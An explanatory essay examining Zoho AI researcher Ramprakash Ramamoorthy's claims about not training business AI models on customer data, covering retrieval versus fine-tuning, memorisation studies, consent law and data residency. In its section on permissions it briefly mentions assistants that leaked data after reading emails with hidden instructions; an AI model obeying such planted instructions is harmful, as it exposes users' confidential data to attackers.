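# Ramprakash Ramamoorthy on privacy in business AI and not training models on customer data

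## Ramamoorthy's position and what counts as training on customer data

Ramprakash Ramamoorthy leads AI research at Zoho, an Indian company that sells software to businesses. In interviews since 2024, Ramamoorthy has argued that the data a business puts into its software should benefit only that business. On this view, a software company should not use one customer's records to train AI models that serve other customers, and it should keep those records on servers it runs itself. Zoho sells its products partly by promising to do this, so nearly everything Ramamoorthy says about it is also marketing.

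Ramamoorthy started Zoho's AI research in 2011 as an intern fresh out of college. A second colleague arrived only in 2015, he recalled in a 2024 interview, Futurum Group's *Zoho’s Strategy for Tackling AI Challenges in the Enterprise*. By about 2023 the team had more than 100 engineers. In a staff profile on Zoho's website, he says he heads a central AI team within Zoho Labs, the company's research wing, which helps product groups add AI features. His current title is slightly uncertain. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan called him Head of Zoho Labs after an interview at Zoho's analyst event in March 2026. Annand and Randall, who wrote up an interview at the same event in *From Digital Maturity to AI Value*, called him Director of AI Research. Dell's *The Difference Between AI Pilots and AI That Scales*, a customer story still online in August 2026, also calls him director of AI research,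 so that title is the safer choice.

Zoho is a privately held company founded in 1996 and based in Chennai. Forrester's *ZohoDay 2026* (2026) reports the company's own count of 1 million customer organisations, 150 million users and more than 60 apps. One of the main apps is Zoho CRM (customer relationship management), where sales staff keep their contacts, deals and call notes. Zoho's ManageEngine division makes products for IT departments, such as help-desk software. Zoho calls the AI features across all of these products Zia. They include sales forecasts, summaries, drafted emails and, since September 2026, Zia Chat, which Business Standard's *Zoho launches Zia Chat, enters vertical SaaS with seven industry apps* (2026) describes as a single conversational interface for finding information and analysing data. Zia LLM, a family of language models that Zoho announced in July 2025, is only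 one part of Zia.

### Training, retrieval and the models behind Zia

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers so that its outputs better fit a set of examples. Those examples then influence the model's outputs for everyone who uses it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as one company's emails. A shared model is one model that serves many customers. Businesses have reason to worry about shared models because training one on a customer's records can affect its answers to other customers.

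Inference, which is running a trained model to get an answer, does not by itself change those numbers. In retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software looks up records relevant to a user's question and puts them into the model's input along with the question. The model uses the records for that one answer and keeps no trace of them in its numbers.

The type of model also matters. A predictive model produces a score or a category, such as the chance that a deal will close, and can learn from a few hundred records. A language model writes text and learns from trillions of words. Ramamoorthy made this distinction in SecurityBrief Australia's *Zoho backs smaller enterprise LLMs for AI future* (2025), saying that Zoho has purpose-built models that each do one thing, such as picking the best time to contact a customer, and then "there is an LLM which can do 10 things."

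### The claim from 2024 to 2026

Ramamoorthy gave the fullest early version of his position in February 2024. *The ABC of Zoho AI*, a blog post from that year's analyst event, quotes him as saying that Zoho had built foundational models "independent of any of our customer data" and then fine-tuned them to individual customers. He said that using a model trained on one company's data for a competitor that had just signed up would be "basically selling their data".

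By November, Ramamoorthy was making a stronger claim. He told Watson (2024), in *Zoho's AI Director discusses right-sizing AI for business needs*, "Our AI models aren't trained on customer data." Taken literally, this contradicts his February statement, because a model fine-tuned to one customer is trained on customer data.

In its July 2025 press release for Zia LLM, Zoho (2025) again qualified its claim, stating that its "generic AI models" do not train on "consumer data" and do not retain customer information. A month later, in the interview published as Ghatak, *Why Enterprise AI won’t be Plug-and-Play*, Ramamoorthy said that "our models are trained independently per customer" and that each customer has its own AI instance, which "learns only from that data". He openly says here that models train on customer data, and the promise concerns who benefits from that training. In the latest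 version, from March 2026, Frost & Sullivan reported that Zoho does not use customer data to train "general AI models", but this is the analyst's wording, not Ramamoorthy's.

Almost all of this fits the reading that no customer's data go into a shared model, but a model that serves a single customer may learn from that customer's data. Ramamoorthy probably meant this in November and left out the word "shared", since the example of a competitor who has just signed up appears in both February 2024 and August 2025. But a buyer who heard only the November version would expect something that Zoho's own products do not deliver.

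### An insurer and its competitor

Ramamoorthy gave Ghatak the example of an insurance firm that has used Zoho CRM for years. He said its data will not help a competitor who signs up today. If the insurer has several thousand records covering clients, the policies they bought, sales notes and lost deals, what could Zoho do with them?

It could add them to the training data of a shared model. The competitor's staff would then be using a model that had learned from the insurer's data which small firms tend to buy health cover and which pitch works on them. The competitor would gain that advantage without anyone copying a record. Every version of the claim rules out this kind of training.

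Or Zoho could train a model for the insurer alone. Zoho CRM already offers this, and Zoho's help page *Zia Field Prediction* explains it using an invented insurer. An administrator picks the field to predict, such as type of insurance, and the value to predict, such as "Health". They then name a contrasting value, such as automobile cover, and choose the fields the model should learn from, such as income, marital status and family medical history. The feature needs at least 200 suitable records, takes 24 hours to produce its first predictions and retrains its model every two weeks. Each client's record then shows a score, such as an 80% chance that the client will choose health cover. This is training on customer data by any ordinary definition. The competitor who signed up today has no records, so it gets no predictions until it has 200 of its own.

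With retrieval, by contrast, when a salesperson asks for a follow-up email, Zia looks up the contact's history, the stage of the deal and the notes, then passes them to a language model that writes the draft, as Zoho's *How Zia's Generative AI Stays Grounded in Your CRM Data* describes. The competitor gains nothing from this, even if it uses the same language model, because the insurer's records never altered the model. All of Ramamoorthy's wordings permit this use of customer data.

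Feedback is harder to classify. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that when a user such as the salesperson gives a draft a thumbs-down, the feedback helps Zoho reprocess the task with a larger model. That is a second round of inference and trains nothing. But Zoho also says on its CRM page that it logs the feedback and uses it to improve prompts, retrieval and "model behaviour", as Zia "learns from real usage within your organisation". If the improvements stay inside the insurer's account, this is much like the prediction feature. But Zoho's engineers could also study a thousand thumbs-downs and rewrite a prompt that every customer's software uses. The competitor would then have a better product because of the insurer's feedback, even though no model had been trained.

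The phrase "within your organisation" suggests that the improvements stay inside the customer's organisation, but the privacy policy is less clear. Under Zoho's *Summary of our Privacy Policy*, updated in December 2025, customers own the "service data" they entrust to Zoho's apps, and Zoho processes those data only on their instructions. Zoho also collects information about how people use its products, including their clicks, and uses it to improve them. A thumbs-down could count as either kind of data, because it is a click but also a judgement on text that the software made from service data.

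Zoho's other written commitments also lack a single definition of training on customer data. In the strictest, the *Zia Privacy Principles* for its file-storage product WorkDrive, Zoho undertakes not to use customer data, including files, prompts and outputs, to "train or improve" its AI models. Read strictly, that would exclude even a model tuned for the insurer alone. ManageEngine's *Even with AI, your data is yours alone* advertises nearly the opposite: "Every AI model we deliver is trained and run on your data", with the data never leaving the customer's environment. The two statements describe different practices, but both can be true because they cover different products, and both would keep the insurer's records away from its competitor.

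Retrieval is compatible with all these wordings. They differ on the other uses as follows, where "open" means the wording is inconclusive.

| Wording | Training a shared model | Training a model for the insurer alone | Training on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, *The ABC of Zoho AI* | No | Yes | Only in the insurer's own model |
| November 2024, Watson | No | No | No |
| July 2025, press release by Zoho | No | Open | Not in generic models |
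| August 2025, Ghatak | No | Yes | Only in the insurer's own model |
| March 2026, Frost & Sullivan | No | Open | Not in general models |
| WorkDrive policy, Zoho | No | No | No |
| Product page, ManageEngine | No | Yes | Only in the insurer's own model |

The most useful wording for the insurer may be in Zoho's *Zia Agents*, the terms of service for a tool that customers use to build AI agents (software that carries out tasks by calling a model). The terms allow a customer's prompts and documents to be processed "solely" for building, configuring and operating that customer's agents. This wording does not mention training, but the purposes it lists include neither shared training nor general product improvement. Unlike an interview, the terms are a contract, but they cover only one service, and Zoho reserves the right to make changes that bind any customer who keeps using it.

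### Whether the language models learn from each customer

Ramamoorthy said that Zoho trains its models "independently per customer", but he did not say which models. The interview was largely about Zia LLM, so a reader could easily conclude that each customer gets a language model trained on its own records.

Zoho could not plausibly train a separate language model from scratch for each customer. According to Zoho's *Zia LLM* product page, the largest of its first three models, with 7 billion internal numbers or "parameters", took 50 days to train on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ghatak puts Zoho's investment at 256 Nvidia chips. With that many, the company could complete about fifteen such runs a year, but it has a million customer organisations. Fine-tuning takes far less computing. A company can keep a small set of adjustments for each customer on top of one common model, so a per-customer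 language model is possible in principle, but most of Zoho's product documents describe something else.

The clearest of them is ManageEngine's *ServiceDesk Plus Cloud Artificial Intelligence Related FAQ's*, which covers a help-desk product. The product's predictive features, such as filling in support ticket fields, use separate models for each organisation, trained only on that organisation's history. The software needs at least 100 past requests to start, and it retrains every seven days on at most 10,000 records. ManageEngine deletes the trained model if the customer switches the feature off. For the generative features, ManageEngine describes only prompt engineering, which means adjusting the instructions and context given to the model. It does no pre-training or re-training on the customer's data and does not store prompts for future training.

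Zoho CRM makes the same division. It uses retrieval for drafts and summaries, but trains separate predictive models for each organisation on that organisation's own records. However, the CRM page about predictions is carelessly worded. Zoho writes that Zia trains "primarily" on the organisation's data near the top of the page and "exclusively" on it near the end. The difference would matter to the insurer, because "primarily" allows for data from elsewhere.

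Zoho's claims about Zoho Desk, its customer-support product, are harder to interpret. *Setting up Generative AI Services* says in a single sentence that Zia never trains on customer data and that it trains "exclusively on the knowledge base articles". But the customer writes those help articles, so they are customer data too. A second Zoho Desk page makes the same distinction for Answer Bot, the feature that replies from those articles. It says that Zoho trains Answer Bot on the customer's knowledge base, while ticket conversations are "only used for generation and not training". "Train" here probably just means that the software indexes the articles for later retrieval. If it has its usual meaning, Zoho is tuning a language model on each support customer's documents.

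Zoho's documents support per-customer training for predictive models. For language models, ManageEngine rules it out in one product, and the CRM page suggests that Zoho uses retrieval instead. Ramamoorthy's description of Zia LLM in SecurityBrief Australia also suggests that the model is not trained per customer. He said the language model is "horizontal", while the agents that Zoho builds on it are specific to an industry. The best evidence for per-customer training of language models is his February 2024 remark about foundational models fine-tuned to individual customers, but he made it seventeen months before Zoho announced Zia LLM and may have meant other models. The available evidence is not enough to determine whether Zoho trains language models per customer across the suite as a whole.

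### The training data of Zia LLM

Zoho says it built Zia LLM from scratch. It trained the model on a "mix of public and proprietary datasets" of 2 to 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The product page gives no breakdown, and "proprietary" could cover text that Zoho licensed, text that its staff wrote, or material from Zoho's own business, which runs on Zoho's software. Training on customers' records would break the company's promise, and the July 2025 press release does seem to exclude them. The release uses the phrase "consumer data", which is odd for a company whose customers are businesses, but the same sentence also mentions "customer information", so this looks like loose drafting rather than a loophole.

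A promise about Zia LLM also covers less than a customer might assume, because the features called Zia have often run on other models. Zoho says that Zia in Zoho Desk uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ManageEngine lists Qwen and Meta's LLaMA for its help-desk product, and notes that Zoho's own model was not yet available for it. Zoho promises not to train these models on its customers' data, but it had no control over what Alibaba and Meta trained them on. In its WorkDrive policy, Zoho describes its in-house model as "built on open-source models", but on the Zia LLM page it denies having fine-tuned anyone else's. Either WorkDrive uses a different model or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

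## Arguments from ownership, competition and consent

Ramamoorthy usually starts from ownership. "Your data is your data", he said in *The ABC of Zoho AI*, and it "should work just for you". But owners can lend or sell what they own. A firm could let Zoho train on its sales records in return for a discount, so Ramamoorthy needs a further reason against such a deal. His interviews suggest three: the firm's rivals would benefit, data are a bad way to pay for software, and the people whose details are in the records have not agreed. He made these points in answers of a few sentences, so some of the steps between them are reconstructed here.

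### What a shared model would carry to a competitor

The argument from competition lies behind his remark about "selling their data". It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A firm's data contain its business secrets.
2. A shared model trained on those data carries some of the secrets' value to every firm that uses the model, including rivals.
3. So a vendor that offers the model to a rival is in effect selling the first firm's data.

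Ramamoorthy calls a firm's data its "secret sauce". This is true of some of that data, such as the prices the firm offered and its notes on lost deals, but a CRM system also holds public addresses and standard emails. A vendor could train only on the harmless data, but would have to separate it from the rest for every customer.

It is harder to say whether a model really passes secrets on. The most obvious way would be to repeat them word for word. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tested for this in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* by fine-tuning small open models on up to a million short passages from each of six collections, going through the data once. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly, leaving out passages it could already complete before fine-tuning. One model with 1.4 billion parameters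 reproduced 0.015% of passages from ordinary web pages, but 4.6% of those from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company.

The Enron figure is the better guide to a CRM system, which is full of emails. But it probably overstates the loss of secrets, since Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorisation in emails to repeated and templated text. They also found that larger models memorise more, with a tenfold increase in size multiplying the rate by an estimated 2.5 to 7.

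In some settings, language models are much more likely to reproduce personal details that are repeated in their training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that came just before each one. Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Google's Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten repetitions but 61.7% at fifty. The models reproduced few or none of the details that appeared only once, but the address of a client's main contact could easily appear fifty times in a CRM system.

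Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker effect in models fine-tuned on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. The difference may come from the task. Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the planted details, whereas the hospital models only saw names in their input while learning to write follow-up plans. Given the text just before a name, LLaMA-3.2-1B completed one name correctly both before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers added the name's first letter, it completed 25 before fine-tuning and 91 after.

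All of these tests start from text the attacker already has. A competitor would not usually have the insurer's private emails to use as prompts, although Szep and colleagues found that more elaborate prompts can extract more. Verbatim leakage is a real risk for the people named in the records, but an unreliable way for a rival to learn a firm's strategy.

A model can also reveal facts about its training dataset as a whole. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, a 2025 paper, shows that attackers can work out such facts from fine-tuned models. They might learn the ratio of men to women in a hospital's data, or the share of deals an insurer lost on price. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that trains the model further to push its outputs towards a chosen ratio. The risk to a single firm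 is greatest when a model has learned from that firm alone, because a model trained on thousands of customers would mostly reveal the average of the pool. These attacks are therefore a greater threat to the per-customer models Ramamoorthy favours than to the shared ones he rejects, though only if outsiders can query them.

That leaves general skill, such as knowing which small firms tend to buy health cover. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated memorised text from generalisation and estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for Zoho's 7-billion-parameter model, it could store about 3 gigabytes, or about a hundredth of a bit for each of the 2 to 4 trillion tokens in its training data. A model trained at that scale has to learn mostly patterns, although a few thousand customer records used for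 fine-tuning would easily fit. Patterns are also what a competitor would want, so the second premise holds, but mainly because of general skill and much less because of leaked text.

This makes "selling" a less fitting word. A salesperson who leaves the insurer for a competitor also takes along a sense of which clients buy what, and few people would say the salesperson had sold the insurer's data. The insurer would also get something back from a shared model, because the model would learn from other firms too. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) analyzes this trade. In its model, giving data to a rival improves the rival's model and can reduce the firm's market share, but the paper proves that, in its setting, some data-sharing contract always leaves every firm better off than not sharing. In an earlier economic model, *Strategic Data Sharing between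 Competitors* (2023), the effect on profits also depends on the market and on how the firms collaborate.

But these results concern firms that negotiate a contract. The insurer in Ramamoorthy's example has years of records and the new customer has none, so the insurer would give a lot and get nothing back from that rival. If the vendor trained on those records without asking, the insurer would also be unable to demand compensation. The competition argument is convincing against training without agreement, but it does not show that firms should never pool their data.

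### Paying for software with data

Ramamoorthy also objects to data as a form of payment. In February 2024 he told English, in *Zoho Development Stories*, that the current wave of AI started with "consumer software being subsidized by data". He said people do not pay for search engines or social networks but "pay back with our personal data", which companies use to target ads. That month he applied the same idea to business software, saying that a customer should not let a third party train AI on its data in exchange for "some subsidized software". Zoho had an interest in this argument because it sells subscriptions. It was also a client of the analyst firm that published the interview with English.

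The argument depends on customers getting cheaper software in exchange for their data. Users of a free search engine do, but most businesses already pay for their CRM system. A vendor that charges them full price and also trains on their data gives them no discount in return, which is arguably worse than offering a free service in exchange for data.

The argument also depends on such a bargain being a bad one, and an informed business might disagree. A restaurant chain may not care who learns from its table bookings and may prefer a lower price. It can read the contract, take legal advice and go elsewhere. Ramamoorthy's only reply in the interview was "that's not how it should work".

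A better reply is that the customer cannot tell how much privacy it is giving up. What a model memorises depends on its size, on how often details recur and on the training method, and a customer sees little of this. The data are also hard to withdraw. In an April 2023 interview with Singh, *Businesses need to be Wary of Loopholes in OpenAI’s Data Collection*, Ramamoorthy said that OpenAI would not be able to remove data once a user had entered them. This is too strong as a general claim about training. A vendor can retrain a model without the data, though this is expensive, and Szep and colleagues had some success with "unlearning", an imperfect method that trains a model to stop producing particular details.

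These are reasons for a business to be careful and to ask for a good price. They do not show that accepting would be wrong, at least for data that are the firm's own to trade, though many records in a CRM system are about other people.

### Consent and who can give it

In the April 2023 interview, Ramamoorthy told Singh that organisations must keep individuals fully informed and use all data "with explicit consent". He also appealed to contextual integrity, which he described as the idea that nobody should disclose personal information outside the context in which it was first given. The argument seems to be that people hand over their details for a particular purpose, and that training a model is a different purpose and so needs their agreement.

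The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity is less strict than Ramamoorthy's summary of it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she says that information should be gathered and shared in ways that suit the context and follow its rules for passing information on. Whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms or family history, but not the patient's name, with other doctors to help with a diagnosis. This breaks no rule, even though the information leaves the original conversation.

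The theory also fits poorly with Ramamoorthy's call for explicit consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that relying on notice and consent is fundamentally flawed because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. Clearer privacy policies would not fix this. She proposes instead to set rules for each context on what websites may collect and whom they may share it with. On this view, a client's click on "I agree" would not make it acceptable to train a shared model on the client's medical history.

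How the theory applies to training in general is less clear. Few people have settled expectations about whether a software vendor may learn from their insurer's notes. Training also produces billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, raises a similar problem about bare GPS coordinates, which can fall outside privacy norms because they seem meaningless.

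Contextual integrity also raises a problem for Zoho, because a company could follow Ramamoorthy's rule on training and still move information in ways that Nissenbaum's theory condemns. Ramamoorthy told English that Zoho's strength is "contextual intelligence", meaning that its AI can draw on a company's records across many apps. For employees, he said, this runs "right from recruitment to payroll to projects and tasks". But someone who disclosed a past salary while applying for a job might not expect it to reach the software that helps a manager assign work.

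An administrator who switches on an AI feature can consent on behalf of the company, but the feature may then process the emails of employees, who could find it hard to refuse their employer, and the details of clients, who may never have heard of Zoho. The administrator cannot give personal consent for either group. If, as Ramamoorthy said, explicit consent from every individual were necessary, many of Zoho's own features would be hard to use, including predictions that train only on one customer's records.

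The law requires less than this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for processing personal data, and consent is one of six. Others include carrying out a contract and a company's legitimate interests. Health data usually need an additional justification, such as explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on their staff's consent because of the imbalance of power. A vendor that only follows its customer's instructions can rely on the customer's legal ground, but it needs a separate one to train a shared model for its own purposes.

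A company needs consent to process personal data under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, unless the processing falls under one of the "legitimate uses" that the Act lists, which include some employment purposes (Taxmann, *Lawful Processing and Consent under DPDP Act 2023*). *Section 6 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous" and limited to the data necessary for a stated purpose. A client's consent for an insurer to arrange health cover therefore does not cover the insurer's software vendor training models on the client's data.

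However, these rules were not yet in force in December 2026. According to the commencement dates in the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the definitions and the provisions on a Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025. The rules for consent managers, registered companies that help people give and withdraw consent, took effect a year later. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that individuals' rights, companies' duties and the penalty process start on 13 May 2027. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) found that the government had not finalised appointments to the Board as of 14 November, so nobody could assess the applications that companies could now submit.

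### Could training by agreement keep the benefits?

A drawback of Ramamoorthy's rule is that it prevents customers from sharing a model, which could help a new customer with few records from the first day. One alternative is to train only on the data of customers who opt in. This answers most of the competition argument, because a firm that thinks its secrets are too valuable to share can refuse. It also answers the exchange argument if the firm gets a fair price. However, the firm's employees and clients would still have no say in the decision.

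Another alternative is federated training, in which each firm keeps its records and shares only the adjustments its data make to a common model. But *TRAP* (2026), which studies how models memorise essays, job applications and clinical reports, points out that this does not solve the problem, because the adjustments carry the memorised details.

Ramamoorthy says ManageEngine invests in differential privacy, which offers more protection. During training, the software limits how much any one example can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise. Training on the same data without that example would be almost as likely to produce the same model, so the model can reveal very little about the example. A lower value of a setting called epsilon gives a stronger privacy guarantee.

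Noor and colleagues tried this with epsilon at 5 and extracted none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts. Capping alone was much less reliable, and for one model it increased leakage at fifty repetitions. But private training also reduced accuracy. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 90% to 78% at sorting news stories by topic, and from 79% to 47% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the second task fell less, from 87% to 74%. Szep and colleagues also found that this kind of training was unstable.

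The usual guarantee of differential privacy also fails to address the competition argument, because it covers only a single example, such as one email. The insurer's knowledge of which firms buy health cover is spread over thousands of records, so a model can still learn it when no single record has much influence. A vendor could instead cap the influence of each customer's whole dataset. That would protect business secrets better, but it would need more noise or a very large number of customers. Zoho has a million customer organisations, so it is better placed than most companies to test this.

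So the arguments support a rule that vendors should not train shared models on customers' data without a real agreement and strong safeguards, which is weaker than the flat ban Ramamoorthy defends. A flat ban is still easier to explain, and it spares customers from having to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Not all training is equally risky, though. Andrew Ng notes in *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI* that using customer data only to choose a few settings, such as how fast a model learns, is very unlikely to leak anything.

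### Open models trained on the web

In the 2023 interview with Singh, Ramamoorthy criticised OpenAI because it "crawls millions of websites containing private information" for training data. Such crawling does collect personal details, and *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) gives people's addresses as an example. But Zoho has used Qwen and Llama in its own products, and Alibaba and Meta also trained those models on web data. If OpenAI was wrong to collect this data, it is hard to see why Zoho may benefit when other companies do the same.

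Zoho could reply that its promise is about customers. Public web pages are not its customers' business secrets, and when Zoho runs an open model on its own servers, no customer data go to Alibaba or Meta. This reply defends the competition argument well, but not the consent argument. Someone who put an address on a sports club's website so that members could find the ground did not agree to have it used to train Qwen, and that use is wrong on Ramamoorthy's own account of contextual integrity. Although Zoho did not collect the data, it chose to use a model trained on them.

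Switching to Zia LLM might not remove the problem either, because Zoho trained it partly on "public" datasets that it has not listed. Ramamoorthy could avoid the inconsistency if he stopped demanding explicit consent for all data and defended only the narrower rule about data that businesses entrust to their software provider, but he would then have to give up most of his 2023 criticism of OpenAI.

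## Keeping data within permissions, company servers and national borders

A vendor could follow Ramamoorthy's rule on training and still mishandle its customers' data. A model needs a customer's records to answer questions about them, and the rule does not cover who sees the answer, whose machines process the records or which country those machines are in. Zoho's promise that data stay where they belong could refer to an employee's permissions, Zoho's own servers or a national border. Data kept within one of these limits can still cross another. For example, an assistant could show a salary to the wrong colleague without the salary leaving Zoho's servers or the country.

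### Permissions inside the customer's company

Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that an AI agent installed by a colleague "can't peek into your payroll or appraisal data". Zoho relies on search to enforce these permissions. He called search a neglected part of business AI and said that letting a language model summarise an inbox with no access boundaries would be "a huge privacy issue".

Suppose a sales manager at the insurer asks Zia what the company knows about a colleague. Going by Ramamoorthy's description and Zoho's documents, the software would work roughly like this:

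1. It limits the search to the insurer's account. In its description of the CRM system's architecture, Zoho says that every query carries the customer's organisation number as a filter, so another company's records cannot come up.
2. It checks which records the manager has permission to open.
3. It retrieves only those records, such as the colleague's deals but not the colleague's salary.
4. It passes those records to the model, which writes an answer.

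The model cannot reveal the salary because it never received it. Withholding it is safer than telling the model to keep it secret, since models do not always follow instructions. Zoho makes the same promise in its WorkDrive policy: "AI does not expand user permissions."

This protection works for retrieval but not for training. If Zoho fine-tuned a language model on all the insurer's personnel files, the model's parameters would contain traces of the salaries, and no search filter could hide them from some employees while showing them to others. Predictive models have a milder version of the problem. A salesperson who is not allowed to open a client's family medical history could still learn something about it from a score that Zia calculated partly from that field.

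The separation between customers is also less physical than Ramamoorthy suggested when he told Ghatak that each customer has its own AI instance. According to Zoho's architecture page, customers share hardware and application code, and the organisation number is "the hard boundary" between them. This is normal for cloud software, but it means customers depend on Zoho filtering by that number correctly every time.

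Correct filtering does not help if the permissions are wrong. If someone in HR shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago, the assistant will treat it as open to everyone. Before the assistant, a colleague would have had to know the file existed. Assistants with correct permissions have also leaked data after reading malicious content, such as an email with hidden instructions.

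Zia Chat makes all of this more important because, according to Rediff's *Zoho Launches AI-Powered Zia Chat And Industry-Specific SaaS Solutions* (2026), it works across sales, marketing, support, HR and finance. A year before the September 2026 launch, Zoho was more cautious. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that it was starting with fixed actions, such as a "summarize" button, and would add free-form prompts over time. He also told SecurityBrief Australia that Zoho was "never going to expose" its language model through a chatbot, though he probably meant a general one like ChatGPT. A summarize button usually works on something the user has already opened, but a chat window accepts any question, so the software has to search several apps and apply the right permissions in each. A salary hidden in the payroll app may also appear in a budget or an email about a job offer.

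Some tasks need only part of a record. In the interview that Annand and Randall wrote up, Ramamoorthy gave the example of an organisation that used AI to assign support tickets and found that the software also needed data on who was on leave, which meant connecting it to the HR system. The support manager needs to know that a colleague is away but not that the colleague is having chemotherapy, so a permission that opens or closes the whole leave record is too crude.

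Zoho's AppOS, a platform for building apps on its software, is meant to make such rules easier to apply, because the apps inherit the customer's permissions and business rules. Ramamoorthy calls it "vibe coding with brakes". But Forrester warned that putting so many apps on one shared data foundation concentrates risk in that layer, including in how it handles identity and data access. Zia Chat, which came out months later, makes the warning more relevant because it searches many apps at once.

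### Zoho's servers and the size of its models

Permissions restrict a customer's employees, but not the software vendor or its suppliers. To restrict those, Zoho relies on running its own data centres and models. Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that Zoho built Zia LLM because of cost and because it couldn't know what a model provider might do with the data. He said typical business-software companies pay "a huge chunk of their profits" to data-centre providers and, increasingly, to model providers. Zoho decided about 15 years ago to avoid paying data-centre providers, and now wants to avoid paying model providers too.

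If Zoho runs the model itself, one fewer company could read the insurer's records, lose them or change its terms. The insurer still has to trust Zoho's staff and security. Zoho also doesn't always own the data centres it uses. In Australia, it keeps its own servers in commercial data centres in Sydney and Melbourne, according to Rakesh Prabhakar, its country head for Australia and New Zealand, in Computer Weekly's *How Zoho’s full-stack strategy keeps it in control of cost and sovereignty*.

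Zoho spent about $20 million on computing infrastructure between June 2024 and June 2025, including its 256 Nvidia GPUs. Its three language models have 1.3, 2.6 and 7 billion parameters. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that the smallest might be enough to summarise a paragraph, while drafting a customer support email might need the largest. Zoho's software chooses between them automatically. He estimates that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters can handle around 80% of business uses.

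Model size matters a lot to a company that buys its own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, so it needs at least three chips, and it normally needs far more computing per word. Ramamoorthy said Zoho's AI was handling more than 16 billion calls a month in 2025, or about 6,000 a second, at no extra charge to customers. Many of these calls may have gone to small predictive models, but Zoho clearly had a strong financial reason to keep its language models small.

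The 80% figure is hard to assess because Ramamoorthy did not explain how he arrived at it. It also gives every use equal weight, though the insurer might summarise a thousand emails for every contract it analyses and care much more about the contract. Ramamoorthy conceded to Ghatak that "larger models still reason better", and said Zoho was exploring models of up to 100 billion parameters and investing in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. This reduces computation, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

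Zoho planned to release a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, according to Info-Tech Research Group. But Dell's customer story, still online in August 2026, lists only the original three sizes, as does Zoho's product page. So the larger model was probably late or abandoned, unless both pages were out of date. Zoho says on the product page that its 7-billion-parameter model beats Meta's Llama 2 7B and matches Llama 3 8B. Meta released those models in 2023 and 2024, so they were easy to match by late 2026.

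Ramamoorthy has kept defending small models on other grounds. In March 2026 he told Annand that Zoho prefers language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, or purpose-built systems, partly because smaller models are easier to explain. His examples support this only for the purpose-built systems. A spam filter's decision can be traced to reasons such as the age of a domain or the structure of a link, but the output of a language model with 7 billion parameters can't, even though that is small by current standards.

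Running models in-house has become more expensive. Zoho's co-founder and chief scientist, Sridhar Vembu, wrote in October 2026 that server prices had risen fourfold and AI use was growing rapidly. Zoho had cut its marketing budget and told staff they would not get their usual pay rise, according to Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically*. If AI server prices rose as much, repeating the $20 million investment would cost about $80 million.

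Prabhakar argues that owning infrastructure gives Zoho some control over such costs. Zoho says Nathu La, the server it designed with Intel, costs 20–30% less to own and run than equivalent hardware and uses 12–18% less power. These savings help, but they are small next to a four-fold price rise, and Zoho still has to buy the chips. Companies that rent computing also face higher prices, but they can more easily switch to a cheaper supplier or stop renting.

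Zoho does not run all of its AI features on its own servers. Its list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf, was last updated on 4 August 2026 and includes ten services whose AI features use an outside provider, evidently OpenAI. The clearest entry is for Bigin, a simpler CRM system for small businesses. Zoho says it shares Bigin customers' records, notes, emails and interaction history with OpenAI "to power Zia AI features", limited to what each feature needs. A small insurer using Bigin could therefore be sending client emails to OpenAI through a Zoho-branded feature.

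This is hard to reconcile with what Zoho's chief strategy officer, Vijay Sundaram, told Jackson in *Zoho’s Distributed Business Provides Unique Perspective on Digital Sovereignty*. Sundaram said that when a customer uses another company's model, Zoho submits the names of the fields, "not necessarily the data", and anonymises them so that the customer's name is never disclosed. That could work for analysing trends in a sales table, but not for summarising emails, because the model has to read them.

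Customers have some control. Most of the ten entries cover only customers who have enabled or subscribed to the relevant feature. Zoho's *Service Specific Sub-processors and Third Parties* explains that some sub-processors are on by default and others off, and that administrators can change these settings.
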